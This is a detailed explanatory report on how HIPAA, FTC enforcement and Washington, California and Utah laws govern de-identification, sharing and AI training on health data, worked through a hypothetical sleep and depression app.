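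These principles are harder to apply to behavioural data. Marta's watch may have sent her count of 3,104 steps to its manufacturer, and she may have shared it with friends on a fitness app. The count may therefore be easier to match to her than a glucose reading, even though both change from day to day. The examples in HHS's guidance come mostly from hospitals. HHS notes that the minutes between doses of medicine may be unique to a patient, but ranks them as a lower risk because few people can see the records needed for a match. An expert who assesses a sleep app has to find out how many companies received the same measurements, which may be difficult.

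That answer can also change over time, so some experts put an expiry date on their findings, though HIPAA does not require one. The expert estimates how computing power and access to other data are likely to develop, then chooses a period during which the protection should hold. Data the clinic has already shared does not automatically lose its de-identified status when the period ends, but an expert needs to re-examine later releases to the same recipient. The example app retrains its model every month, and each new batch of data could reveal more when combined with earlier ones. An expert's approval of the January file alone would therefore not cover December's.

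### Grouping similar records

One common way to lower the risk is k-anonymity, in which every record looks the same as those of at least k − 1 other people. The comparison uses only the features that a recipient could reasonably use to identify someone. Take six of the clinic's patients, whose data the developer wants to release in groups of three:

| Original age, sex and ZIP code | Released age and ZIP code | Depression score |
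|---|---|---|
| 24, woman, 43201 | 20–29, 432 | 0.64 |
| 27, man, 43215 | 20–29, 432 | 0.22 |
| 29, woman, 43206 (Marta) | 20–29, 432 | 0.71 |
| 41, woman, 44102 | 40–49, 441 | 0.35 |
| 44, man, 44113 | 40–49, 441 | 0.80 |
| 48, man, 44109 | 40–49, 441 | 0.15 |

In the original file, no two patients have the same age, so anyone who knows a patient's age can pick out their row. The released version puts each patient in a group of three, so k is 3. A neighbour who knows Marta's age and ZIP code, and knows that she is in the file, has a one-in-three chance of picking her row. The developer had to drop sex because the man of 27 and the woman of 41 would otherwise each be in a group of one.

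HHS describes several techniques that an expert can combine to de-identify data. Generalisation widens values such as ages and ZIP codes, suppression removes values such as sex, and perturbation replaces values with slightly wrong ones, such as an age up to two years off. The guidance illustrates k-anonymity with groups of two, but OCR sets no universal value for k and lets it vary to suit the recipient.

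Even with this method, if all three people in Marta's group had scores above 0.6, the neighbour would learn that hers was high without knowing which row was hers. A bigger problem arises if the developer adds each patient's daily step counts for 30 days. No two patients will match, so every group shrinks to one person. To restore groups of three, the developer might have to reduce the month to "usually under 5,000 steps", which leaves little for a model to learn from.

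The expert could avoid this by concluding that no likely recipient has step counts linked to names to compare with the file. Whether the developer can keep the daily data may depend entirely on that judgement. HHS recognises that experts must balance risk against usefulness, but the risk must be very small however useful the data is.

### Limited data sets

HIPAA has no category called pseudonymised data. The nearest equivalent is the limited data set, which is PHI with some identifiers removed that a clinic can share for research. *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, a page from the law firm Bricker Graydon, reproduces HHS's explanation of why it created the limited data set. In 2002, HHS reported many concerns that the de-identification standard could curtail important research and public health work.

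A limited data set must exclude 16 types of identifier instead of 18. It can keep full dates, town, state and full ZIP code, and the list of excluded identifiers has no catch-all for unique characteristics or codes. Marta's row could therefore keep her hourly steps and a study code. A limited data set also has no actual knowledge condition, because HIPAA continues to protect the data and a contract binds the recipient.

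That contract, the data use agreement, must state what the recipient may do with the data and who may receive or use it. Besides promising not to identify or contact the patients, the recipient must agree to:

- use the data only as the agreement or the law allows;
- maintain appropriate safeguards;
- report any use that the agreement does not permit; and
- hold its agents to the same restrictions.

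If the clinic learns of a pattern of serious violations, it must take reasonable steps to stop them. If those steps fail, it must stop sharing the data and report the problem to HHS.

HIPAA restricts the purposes for which a limited data set can be used, so such a data set suits a university study of sleep and relapse much better than the developer's consumer product. HIPAA does not restrict the purposes for which de-identified data can be used, or require an agreement before a clinic shares it. An ordinary company does not promise to refrain from re-identifying the data just by receiving it. An expert may include an agreement among the safeguards, and a clinic can always ask for one.

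HIPAA's treatment of codes can seem odd to European readers. A Safe Harbor file with the code R5518 in every one of Marta's rows is close in form to pseudonymised data, because the clinic can use the code to look her up at any time. The file is still outside HIPAA's Privacy Rule if it meets the other conditions.

### HHS on machine learning

The 2012 guidance does not mention machine learning. HHS's more recent proposed Security Rule would confirm that HIPAA protects electronic PHI in AI training data. That helps developers who train on identifiable records, but the proposal does not address when records are no longer identifiable.

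HHS published a request for information on AI in clinical care in the Federal Register (2025) on December 23. The request drew 7,330 comments, but none of its ten questions mentioned de-identification. The third covered new legal problems with AI that is not a medical device, and gave privacy and security as examples. Another invited people to name regulations that HHS should change, so commenters could have proposed a new version of Safe Harbor.

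The American Society for Nutrition (2026) told HHS that ambiguities in HIPAA and other rules were hindering development. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, urged the department to put patient protections ahead of faster adoption. EPIC noted that HIPAA stops applying once data is de-identified, and argued that training models on large quantities of protected health information makes improper disclosure more likely. Its example was a Google partnership in which a team removed identifying information from medical data but missed X-rays that showed patients' jewellery, a detail that deleting a list of fields would do little to remove.

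On June 25, 2026, HHS held a webinar about its request for information on AI. The HIPAA Journal's *HHS Provides Update on its Artificial Intelligence RFI* and Olsen's *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (2026) both report that officials had heard the health sector ask for better coordination across HHS, help with implementation and governance, and guidance on which AI tools work well. Discoveries in Health Policy's *The June 25 HHS Update on AI in Clinical Care* (2026), which is based on an automatic transcript, says the event mostly described HHS projects and presented no analysis of the comments. Officials promised further work on governance and evaluation over the following weeks and months. Neither The HIPAA Journal nor Discoveries in Health Policy reports any discussion of de-identification.

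HHS has not said in the regulation, the guidance, the request or the reported webinar whether months of step counts can be a unique identifying characteristic, or whether an expert must consider what a trained model could reveal about its training data. Nor has it said how accurately software must remove names from journals before a company can rely on it, or whether a model trained on PHI is itself PHI. A developer might argue that it is not, citing HHS's example of a health plan report that gives only members' average age, which is not PHI even though it draws on individual records. But unlike an average, a language model can sometimes reproduce text from its training data, such as a journal entry.

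### Should HIPAA keep the fixed list?

Organizations can apply Safe Harbor without a statistician. HHS intended it as a simple method, and a small clinic can work through the 18 identifiers in an afternoon if its data is in labelled columns. Two clinics with the same table should reach much the same result, which an investigator can check. Expert Determination costs more, and it offers less certainty because two competent experts may disagree about what counts as a very small risk.

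The list also removes much of the risk from simple records. Safe Harbor typically leaves only year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code as demographic details. That combination would be unique for 0.04% of US residents, or roughly 136,000 of 341 million, compared with more than 170 million for full birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code. The number who could be named would be smaller, because a unique record does not by itself reveal whose it is.

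Those figures are for records with three demographic fields, but a sleep app may hold thousands of measurements per person. For such data, the Safe Harbor list is too strict in removing the month, which a researcher may need to study winter depression, and too lax in that it may allow 365 daily step counts that no other person shares. Researchers have repeatedly matched supposedly anonymous behavioural records to people, but the actual knowledge condition does not oblige a clinic to act on those findings. Under the pending federal bill, Safe Harbor alone would not be enough.

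The case for dropping the Safe Harbor list is weaker for a billing table than for the app's data. If HHS kept Safe Harbor for short, structured records and required an expert for long behavioural histories and free text, small clinics would keep an inexpensive method where it works best. But a company can choose and pay its own expert, no one has to certify that person, and OCR may never ask to see the analysis. A rule that sent more data to experts would therefore probably need firmer standards for them.

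## What does the Federal Trade Commission require of health apps?

The FTC regulates health apps outside HIPAA mainly through two laws. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices in any industry. The Health Breach Notification Rule requires health app developers to tell users when someone obtains their data without permission. Neither lists permitted uses of data, as HIPAA does, so what a developer may do with data depends heavily on what it has told users.

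### Unfair or deceptive practices

A company's statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. If the company behind the example app promises on the sign-up screen that mood entries stay private, but the analytics kit sends them to an advertiser, a correction deep in the privacy policy is unlikely to stop the promise from being deceptive.

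A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and the benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that injury. A practice can be unfair even if the company promised nothing. For example, Marta cannot avoid the sale of her depression score if she does not know the score exists.

A first violation of section 5 does not usually carry a civil penalty. The FTC tends to settle cases with an order that governs the company's future conduct. In 2023 the FTC put the maximum penalty for breaking such an order at $50,120 per violation. Even a first violation of the Health Breach Notification Rule can bring civil penalties.

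### The Health Breach Notification Rule

Congress called for this rule in 2009, when few people had health apps. The amended version, published as the FTC's *Health Breach Notification Rule* (2024), took effect on July 29, 2024. It applies to companies that offer a "personal health record", which is an electronic record that

- contains identifiable health information about an individual;
- has the technical capacity to draw information from multiple sources; and
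- the individual manages, shares and controls, or someone else does so primarily for her.

The example app meets the first condition, which is that the information must come from or reach a health care provider. Besides clinics, the rule counts as a provider any company whose online service lets people track their sleep, fitness or mental health, among other things, so Marta's bedtimes and mood entries qualify. Her depression score of 0.71 very probably does too, since the FTC includes health information that a company infers from other data.

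The FTC illustrates the second condition with a very similar example, a depression app that accepts users' mood entries and can sync with a wearable sleep monitor. The app is a personal health record even for users who never connect the monitor. Only one source has to supply health information, so a phone's calendar could be the second. An unpublicised or test feature counts, but a connection that would require new code does not. A symptom tracker that relies only on what users type in falls outside the rule until the developer adds another source, such as location.

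The app also meets the third condition because it keeps the records mainly so that users can track their own sleep and mood. The rule therefore covers the consumer version, while the clinic version has to follow HIPAA's breach rule instead.

The amended rule treats unauthorised sharing as a breach. The FTC considered defining authorisation but relied on its earlier guidance and cases instead. Under its 2009 guidance, sharing that improves the service is authorised only if it matches both the company's disclosures and users' reasonable expectations. For anything beyond that, the company must give users a "meaningful choice", and burying the details in a long privacy policy does not meet this requirement.

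The rule can cover the analytics kit's report from Marta's phone even though it contains no name, because the FTC treats device identifiers combined with health information as identifiable if someone could use them to identify a person. Users might expect the supplier to help the company find a broken screen in the app, but they are much less likely to expect it to sort them into advertising groups, so the company should ask their permission before allowing that.

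If the company did not ask, and an advertiser received the data of all 30,000 US users, the company would have to notify each user without unreasonable delay and within 60 days. It would also have to notify the FTC, and the media in any state where the breach affected at least 500 residents. Under the 2024 amendments, the notice to users must generally name the third parties that obtained the data. If a breach happens at a service provider, such as an analytics firm, the provider must notify the app company, which then notifies the users.

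The rule exempts data encrypted to HHS's specifications, but this does not help a company if the recipient can read the data. The rule does not ban any disclosure or limit how long a company keeps data. It is less clear whether the rule could apply when a company uses its own records for a new purpose, such as retraining the risk model. Some commenters asked the FTC to include such uses in the definition of a breach, but the FTC kept its proposed wording, which refers to data breaches and unauthorised disclosures. Section 5 is a firmer basis for a case about training.

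### GoodRx, BetterHelp and Kurbo

The FTC has used these powers in orders involving GoodRx, which sells drug discounts and telehealth services; BetterHelp, which sells online counselling; and Kurbo by WW, which was a weight-management app for children from the company formerly called Weight Watchers.

| Company | What it shared or collected | What it had told users | Payment | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
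| GoodRx (2023) | Medications, health conditions, contact details and advertising identifiers, shared with Facebook, Google and others | It would limit its sharing of health data | $1.5 million penalty | No sharing of health data for advertising |
| BetterHelp (2023) | Email addresses, IP addresses and questionnaire information, shared with Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest | It would use health data only for limited purposes, such as counselling | $7.8 million for refunds | No sharing of health data for advertising; consent before certain other sharing; limits on how long it keeps data |
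| Kurbo by WW (2022) | Children's names, weight, food and exercise, collected without proper notice to parents or their consent | Children under 13 had to sign up through a parent | $1.5 million penalty | Deletion of the data and of models built with it |

The GoodRx case was the first under the Health Breach Notification Rule. The FTC alleged that the company shared data from 2017 to 2020 and never sent the notices that the rule requires. According to the complaint, in 2019 GoodRx made a list of users who had bought particular medications and uploaded their contact details to Facebook, which could match them to profiles.

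BetterHelp had new customers fill out a questionnaire that included questions about depression and suicidal thoughts. The company uploaded the email addresses of all its current and former clients to Facebook (Privacy Security Academy, 2023). The addresses were hashed, but the FTC alleged that BetterHelp knew Facebook could reverse the hashing. Facebook then found similar people and showed them BetterHelp's advertisements, which, according to the FTC, brought in tens of thousands of paying users.

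The FTC's complaint treated these email addresses as health information because they came from a counselling service, so each one revealed that its owner had sought therapy. The law firm Wilson Sonsini counts two claims of unfairness and six of deception in the complaint, all based on section 5. A sleep app that uploaded a hashed list of its "high depression risk" users would disclose even more specific health information.

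The order also required BetterHelp to tell the recipients to delete the data. BetterHelp had not limited how they could use it, so Facebook and others were free to use it for research and to improve their advertising. The FTC's summary of the order does not mention any models that the recipients improved with it.

The Kurbo order went further by requiring WW to destroy any models or algorithms it had developed, in whole or in part, with improperly collected data, and to delete the data itself. The FTC had made a similar demand in 2021 of Everalbum, a photo app that used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The FTC brought the Kurbo case under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which requires companies to notify parents and get their consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. Kurbo let younger children sign up if they claimed to be at least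 13, and hundreds of users later changed their birth dates to show they were younger.

Destroying a model can cost a company much more than a penalty. If the example app had improperly collected records from 500 children, an order like Kurbo's would require the company to discard its risk model and train a new one on the remaining records. It could do that fairly easily if it had logged which records went into each version. Without that log, it might have to discard every model it had trained. The FTC has not used this remedy in every case, and it reached the Kurbo and Everalbum orders through settlements, so no court ruled on the remedy in those cases.

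### Flo Health

The case against Flo, a period-tracking app, began with the FTC and later went before a jury. The app asked new users whether they wanted to get pregnant or just track their cycle, and when their last period had started. Flo had promised to keep such information private, but its app contained software development kits from Facebook, Google and other companies, similar to the analytics kit in the example app.

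Such a kit reports "events", which the app's developer chooses and names. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Amended Order re Post-Trial Motions* (2025), Flo created custom events that captured users' menstruation and pregnancy information, and the kits sent these to Meta and Google. An event's name can therefore disclose health information. In the example app, "screen 4 opened" would reveal little to someone who did not know the app, but "low mood logged" would reveal something about Marta's health to the supplier.

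The Wall Street Journal reported on the practice in February 2019. The FTC announced a settlement with Flo in January 2021 and finalized it that June. Flo had to notify affected users, tell the recipients to destroy the data, get consent before sharing health information again, and have an outside party review its privacy practices, but it did not pay a penalty. Two commissioners objected that the FTC should also have charged Flo under the Health Breach Notification Rule. In September 2021 the FTC adopted a policy statement that applied the rule to most health apps, and it wrote that position into the rule's 2024 amendments.

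Flo's users also sued, and the trial began in July 2025. Google and the analytics company Flurry had already settled, and Flo settled during the trial. The judge saw "an insurmountable problem" with a claim against Flo under California's medical confidentiality law, because the evidence did not fit the law's definitions of a patient, a health care provider or medical information. The only claim that reached the jury was against Meta, under a California law against eavesdropping on confidential communications. The jury unanimously found Meta liable.

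On September 17, 2025, the judge refused Meta's request to overturn the verdict. He found that the evidence for treating the users as a class included how Meta used their data for its advertising business and machine-learning technologies. He also held that the users were injured whether or not anyone later anonymised the data. By that reasoning, a supplier that strips identifiers after receiving the data may already have caused the harm.

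Meta could have to pay $8 billion in damages. The users asked for $5,000 each, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Wants to Dodge Billions in Damages in Flo App Privacy Case* (2025), and their lawyer estimated that there could be 1.6 million claimants, according to Bloomberg Law's *Flo Privacy Suit May Cost Meta Billions as Judge Backs Users* (2025). The judge signalled that he favoured the users' plan but did not rule at that hearing. Labaton Keller Sucharow's *Frasco v. Flo Health Inc*, a page by the users' lawyers updated on June 30, 2026, gives no damages figure for Meta but puts the settlements with Flo, Google and Flurry at $59.5 million. The judge said in late October that he would give those settlements final approval, according to Law360's *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal*.

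### De-identification and hashing

The FTC set out its general test for de-identified data in a 2012 report, *Protecting Consumer Privacy in an Era of Rapid Change*. A company has to do three things:

1. Take reasonable measures to de-identify the data. It needs a justified, reasonable level of confidence that nobody can reasonably link the data to a particular consumer, computer or other device.
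2. Commit publicly to keeping the data de-identified and not trying to re-identify it.
3. Forbid recipients by contract to re-identify it.

The report also recommends that a company keeping both identifiable and de-identified versions of data store them separately. These recommendations are not regulations, but they show what the FTC considers reasonable.

Unlike HIPAA's Safe Harbor, the FTC's test requires a public commitment and a contract. It also covers devices, so a file in which each row can be tied to a recognisable phone would fail even if nobody knew the owner's name. But the FTC has no equivalent of Safe Harbor's list of 18 identifiers, so the example app could keep Marta's bedtime of 01:47 if it had good reason to be confident that nobody could link it to her or her phone. The FTC has not explained how to establish that for a year of step counts.

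The Health Breach Notification Rule gives companies a simpler option because it excludes information if there is no reasonable basis to think it could identify someone. The FTC cited this exclusion when it declined commenters' request for a separate definition of de-identified data, and it added that data de-identified to HHS's standards qualifies. A Safe Harbor file is therefore outside the rule, but a company that describes the file misleadingly could still violate section 5.

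In July 2024, FTC staff warned companies not to claim that hashing makes personal data anonymous. Even a hash that nobody has reversed can be used to track a person or device. Trial and error can also reverse a hash quickly. The FTC's former chief technologist Ed Felten wrote in 2012 that a computer could do this for a Social Security number in less time than it takes to get a cup of coffee, and the staff noted that it now takes seconds.

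The staff took the same view of other identifiers. Premom, a fertility app, had promised to share only "non-identifiable data", but it sent users' advertising and device identifiers to Google and the analytics company AppsFlyer. It paid a $100,000 penalty in 2023.

The 2024 post says data is "anonymous" only if it can never be associated with a person again. The 2012 test requires only reasonable confidence. An app company that meets the 2012 test would therefore be wise to call its data de-identified and explain what it removed, because the data probably doesn't meet the 2024 standard for "anonymous."

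### Training on data that users have already provided

In February 2024, FTC staff warned that it may be unfair or deceptive for a company to start using people's data to train AI and tell them only through a quiet, retroactive change to its terms of service or privacy policy. In January 2024, they had warned companies that sell access to AI models to keep their promises about customers' data, including promises not to train on it.

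In 2023 the FTC charged 1Health, a genetic testing company, with retroactively changing its privacy policy to expand the kinds of third parties that could receive customers' data, without properly notifying people who had already provided their data. The order required the company to pay $75,000 for refunds.

Suppose Marta signed up for the example app in 2025, when the company promised in its policy to use her data only to provide the service. In 2026 the company edits the policy to allow training on journals. New users who see a clear notice can decide whether to join on those terms, but Marta wrote her entries under the old promise. The safer course is to ask her and leave out her earlier entries unless she agrees. An email saying "we've updated our privacy policy" would probably not be enough.

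### What the present Commission is pursuing

On July 29, 2026, the FTC, California and Utah sued Hims & Hers, a telehealth and wellness company. The FTC alleges that the company gave Meta and Snap lists of certain customers and used tracking tools that automatically reported visitors' actions on its website, despite promising to protect patients' privacy. The GoodRx and BetterHelp cases involved much the same practices. The suit also concerns subscriptions that customers found hard to cancel. Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah Sues Hims & Hers for Charging Consumers Without Consent* (2026) lists restitution, civil penalties and the surrender of profits among the remedies sought. Hughes (2026) reports in *FTC sues Hims & Hers over alleged privacy violations, deceptive billing practices* that the company calls the claims "baseless".

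The FTC's own claims in the complaint rest on section 5 and a law on online subscriptions, not on the Health Breach Notification Rule, which remains in force. The FTC's *Rescission of Policy Statement*, issued after the Hims & Hers suit, withdraws only the 2021 statement on health apps. It says that the 2024 amendments superseded the statement and that withdrawing it also serves President Trump's deregulatory agenda. Apps that the amended rule covers have the same duties as before.

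The Commission has also investigated companies that offer chatbots. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions, especially for children and teenagers. It also asked how they use or share personal information from conversations. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, it reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. These investigations do not set new requirements for a sleep app with a hosted chatbot, but they suggest that the FTC may ask what happens to the conversations.

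### Do companies have clear enough rules?

Critics object that the FTC makes policy through individual cases. A settlement binds only the company that signs it, and usually no judge has decided whether the FTC read the law correctly. Other companies have to work out what the settlement means for them.

Business groups raised related objections to the 2024 rule, arguing that Congress had meant to cover a narrow set of health records and that the FTC should use its formal rulemaking procedure under the FTC Act if it wanted to regulate more broadly. Some complained that almost every app draws on more than one source, if only for analytics. The FTC replied that its definitions closely follow the statute and that an app must also meet the other conditions, but it conceded that whether an app is a personal health record is "a fact-intensive inquiry".

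The formal procedure is slow, partly because Congress restricted the FTC's powers in response to its 1978 proposal to limit television advertising of sugary food to children. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) compares the agency's recent approach to AI with that episode. A detailed rule could also become outdated, and the FTC kept some of the 2024 definitions broad to allow for new technology.

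The objection is fairly weak for advertising. GoodRx, BetterHelp, Premom and Flo all allegedly broke promises about health data by sharing it. Companies can learn from these cases, without a detailed regulation, that they should keep their promises and ask users before sharing their data.

The objection is more convincing for AI. None of these orders states what a sleep app must tell users before it trains a model on their bedtimes, or when a long record of someone's behaviour counts as de-identified, so a careful company could reasonably get either wrong. The Hims & Hers suit is unlikely to answer those questions, but the law firm Venable expects it to be an important test of recent privacy theories if it goes ahead (*FTC and States Take Action Against Hims & Hers*, 2026). Unlike a settlement, a judgment would show other companies how a court reads the law on sharing health data with advertisers.

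## What do US state laws and the pending federal bill add?

Some states have passed laws for health data that HIPAA does not cover, so developers there don't have to rely only on FTC settlements for guidance. Washington's law matters most for the example app because its definition of health data includes health information that an algorithm infers. California and Utah have narrower rules that could also apply. A pending federal bill, S. 3097, would set a national minimum.

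### Health data in Washington

Washington's My Health My Data Act became law on April 27, 2023. *The Washington State ‘My Health, My Data’ Act* (Slater, Lamont and Rice, 2023) reports that the law's drafters wanted to protect health data that HIPAA's Privacy Rule doesn't cover. Regulators had been paying more attention to such data since the Supreme Court ended the federal right to abortion in 2022.

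The Act applies to any company that does business in Washington or aims its products at people there, if the company decides why and how to collect health data. The example app's company would count as a small business because it handles health data on fewer than 100,000 consumers a year, but small businesses are not exempt. They only had a later deadline for complying with the main sections, which Washington State's *My Health My Data FAQ* (2025) gives as June 30, 2024, three months after the deadline for larger companies.

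Washington State Legislature's *RCW 19.373.010* defines consumer health data under the Act as personal information that someone can reasonably link to a consumer and that identifies her physical or mental health status, whether past, present or future. Examples include symptoms, bodily functions and biometric data. They also include health information that a company derives from nonhealth information by any means, "including algorithms or machine learning".

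For the example app, the definition gives these results:

| What the company holds | Is it consumer health data? |
|---|---|
| Mood of 3 | Almost certainly, as a measurement of a symptom |
| Bedtime of 01:47 | Probably, since sleep is arguably a bodily function |
| Depression score of 0.71 | Yes, as an inference about a health condition |
| Typing rhythm, if the app recorded it | Yes, if it contains identifying information |
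| A phone's identifier and "screen 4 opened" | Only if it reveals, or someone uses it to infer, something about the user's health |

Washington's definition of biometric data expressly includes keystroke patterns, so it covers the typing entry, whose status HIPAA leaves open. Marta's data is still personal information after the company replaces her name with 7QK2, because the term includes data tied to a persistent unique identifier, such as a cookie or device number.

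Whether bedtimes are health data would make little difference to the depression score, because the Act also covers health information derived from nonhealth information. The state attorney general gives a similar example, in which a retailer uses shoppers' purchases to give them a pregnancy prediction score.

A court would probably protect a wrong score too, although it is harder to classify. If Marta is not depressed, 0.71 does not literally identify her mental health status. But the clause on inferences covers information that a company processes "to associate or identify" a consumer with a health condition, and the company makes that association whether or not the model is right. If wrong scores were not protected, a company could also defend itself by proving that its model was inaccurate.

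### Consent to an inference

Under the Act, a company needs a consumer's consent to collect her health data for a specified purpose, unless the collection is necessary to provide something she asked for. The Act defines "collect" to include "infer" and "derive", so calculating Marta's depression score counts as collection even though no new data leaves her phone.

If Marta signed up because the app advertised a depression score, the company can say that calculating it is necessary for the service she requested. If she signed up to track her sleep and the company calculates the score in the background, it needs her consent before the first overnight run. Monthly retraining needs its own justification. Asking for her consent would be safer, because the company can provide her sleep chart without training a model on her records.

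Consent must be a clear affirmative act. A company cannot obtain it through general terms of use or deceptive design, or by treating a closed pop-up as agreement. Consent to share data must be separate from consent to collect it, according to Terms.Law's *Washington My Health My Data Act*.

Sending Marta's question to the language-model vendor does not count as sharing if the vendor is only a processor and the disclosure fits the purpose the company described to her. A vendor that trained its own general models on her journal would be hard to describe as only a processor, and so is the analytics supplier when it sorts users into groups for its own advertising business.

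A sale of health data requires a signed authorisation that names the buyer and expires after a year. The Act defines a sale as an exchange for money "or other valuable consideration", so a supplier that offers its kit free in return for health data may be buying the data. Few users are likely to authorise the sale of their mood entries to an analytics firm.

Marta can also demand a list of the third parties that received her data and have the data deleted. The company must pass her deletion request on to its processors and everyone else it shared the data with, and they must comply. The analytics supplier therefore could not keep its own copy of her taps after she deleted her account. The company can take up to six months to clear its backups.

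### De-identified data in Washington

De-identified data falls outside the Act. The definition closely follows the FTC's three-part test but also requires that nobody can reasonably use the data to infer information about an identifiable consumer. The word "infer" could matter for grouped data. If everyone in Marta's group has a high depression score, a neighbour can learn that hers is high without finding her row.

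Data de-identified under HIPAA's Safe Harbor does not automatically meet this definition. The Act exempts data de-identified by a HIPAA method only if it came from HIPAA-protected information or certain other regulated health records. The clinic version's training file could therefore be exempt, while an identical file from the consumer version would have to meet Washington's own test.

Research data is separately exempt if an institutional review board or similar independent body oversees the project and finds that the company has reasonable safeguards. The research must also be in the public interest, which would be hard to show for routine work on a commercial risk model.

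### Suing under the Washington Act

Any violation of Washington's My Health My Data Act is automatically a violation of the state's Consumer Protection Act, so both individuals and the attorney general can sue. WilmerHale's *First Lawsuit Filed Under Washington’s My Health My Data Act* (2025) notes that Connecticut and Nevada have passed similar laws that do not let individuals sue.

Consumers still have to show that the violation injured their business or property. A user distressed that an advertiser learned her depression score may struggle to do that, although she could argue that she would not have paid for the app had she known. A court can triple the damages, up to $25,000, and award legal fees. The Act does not set a fixed sum per person like the $5,000 that Flo's users sought under California's eavesdropping law.

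A Washington resident named Maxwell filed the first private suit, a proposed class action against Amazon, on February 10, 2025. It concerns a software development kit that Amazon supplies to other app developers, similar to the analytics kit in the example app. She alleges that Amazon used its kit to collect her health data, including biometric data and precise location, without consent.

The complaint may have been a weak first test. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Amazon Faces Lawsuit Under Washington’s My Health My Data Privacy Law* notes that the complaint does not allege that Amazon connected the locations to an individual or identified sensitive places such as clinics. The Act covers precise location only if it could reasonably indicate that someone was trying to obtain health services or supplies, and a record of a phone in a supermarket usually would not. A claim about the example app's depression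 scores would not have this weakness, because the company produces them specifically to assess users' health.

Lawyers were still waiting for the first court decision on the Act's reach in May 2025, according to a report on Law360's case page, *Maxwell et al v. Amazon.com Inc*. The reading of the inference clause above is therefore based on the Act's text and the attorney general's guidance, not on a court decision.

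### California's three sets of rules

The California Consumer Privacy Act covers all kinds of personal data. It applies to a company only if its annual revenue exceeds about $26.6 million, if it buys, sells or shares the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or if it earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing such information. The example app's company, with 30,000 US users, might well be too small to be covered.

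If California's law covers the company, Marta's depression score is personal information, because the law includes inferences that a business uses to build a profile of someone's characteristics or "psychological trends". The law also recognises that AI systems can contain personal information. But California generally lets a business collect adults' data unless they object, while Washington requires consent first. Adults in California can tell the company to stop selling their data and to limit its use of sensitive information, including health information.

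California defines de-identified data much as Washington does, but it lets a business try to re-identify its own data to test whether its de-identification methods work. This exception makes sense for a sleep app, since trying to re-identify a few hundred users from their step counts may be the best way to find out how well those methods protect them.

A 2020 amendment, AB 713, mostly exempts patient data from California's consumer privacy law if the data has been de-identified under HIPAA and comes from records protected by HIPAA, the state's medical-confidentiality law or the federal rules on human research. The amendment forbids any business or person to re-identify the data or try to, with exceptions that include treatment, public health and certain research. The holder of the data can also hire someone to test its de-identification, under a contract that forbids any other use of the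 results.

Since January 2021, anyone who sells or licenses this data has also had to put certain terms in the contract if either party lives or does business in California. The contract must

- state that the data includes de-identified patient information;
- prohibit the recipient from re-identifying it or trying to; and
- forbid the recipient to pass it on unless the next recipient accepts the same or stricter limits.

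HIPAA requires none of these terms for a Safe Harbor file. If the Ohio clinic licenses its patients' de-identified sleep data to the developer, and the developer sells its app in California, their contract needs all three terms. The ban would also stop the developer from matching the file with the original records it holds as the clinic's contractor, unless an exception applied. The amendment does not change HIPAA's de-identification methods.

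The third set of rules is the Confidentiality of Medical Information Act, which limits what health care providers may disclose. Since January 2023, it has treated companies as providers if they offer a "mental health digital service" to consumers for certain purposes, such as managing their information or a medical condition. An app or website counts as such a service if it markets itself as facilitating mental health services and uses the information it collects to facilitate them. Protected information includes a user's "inferred or diagnosed" mental health or substance use disorder.

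The company's marketing could therefore decide whether this law applies. A company whose app offers "better sleep and a mood diary" can fairly argue that the app does not facilitate mental health services. That argument is much weaker if the app store page invites users to check their depression risk and discuss low moods with a chatbot. Covered companies generally need a signed authorisation to disclose medical information unless the law makes an exception. A patient can seek $1,000 for a negligent release without proving actual harm.

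The judge in the Flo trial found that the evidence against the period-tracking app did not meet the same law's definitions. The data sharing in that case took place before California extended the law to mental health apps in 2023 and reproductive health apps in 2024, so similar companies today have limited reason to rely on the decision.

### Mental health chatbots

Utah's law on mental health chatbots, HB 452, took effect on May 7, 2025. It covers generative AI that holds conversations like those between a person and a therapist, if the supplier presents it as able to provide therapy or help with mental health conditions, or if a reasonable person would believe that it can. It does not cover tools that only play scripted meditations. The example app's hosted model is probably not covered if it only explains users' sleep charts, but it may well be if it responds to "I feel hopeless again"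 with several rounds of supportive conversation.

The main restriction, as summarised in Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker*, is that suppliers may not sell or share individual users' data with third parties, apart from some clinical exceptions. Another exception, more relevant to the example app, lets the company send identifiable health information to a contractor that needs it to make the chatbot work. Both must then follow HIPAA's privacy rules as if the company were a covered entity and the contractor a business associate. A consumer app that HIPAA does not otherwise cover could therefore need a HIPAA-style contract with its language-model vendor for its Utah users.

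The chatbot may advertise a product during a conversation only if it clearly labels the advertisement and discloses any business relationship behind it. The supplier cannot use what people type to choose which products to advertise to them, so a message about sleeplessness cannot prompt an advertisement for a mattress. The supplier must also tell users that they are talking to AI. The state can fine the supplier up to $2,500 per violation.

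Other chatbot laws focus less on data. New York's rules on "AI companions", which took effect on November 5, 2025, mainly concern how a chatbot responds to signs of self-harm and whether users know it is not human. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) found that states were still passing laws on chatbots and on the use of AI by insurers and health care providers, with a focus on disclosure to users. Many states had considered bills on liability for harm caused by AI tools, but none had passed one in 2026 by the time of that review.

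Illinois legislators have considered a broader health privacy law, the Protect Health Data Privacy Act. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 93* (2026), which Representative Mary Beth Canty filed on May 31, 2026, would replace the bill's text with that act.

### The Health Information Privacy Reform Act

Senator Bill Cassidy introduced the federal bill, S. 3097, on November 4, 2025. It would direct HHS, in consultation with the FTC, to write privacy, security and breach rules for health information that HIPAA does not protect. The Senate HELP Committee's *S. 3097, Health Information Privacy Reform Act* names certain health apps and wearable-device platforms among the bill's intended targets.

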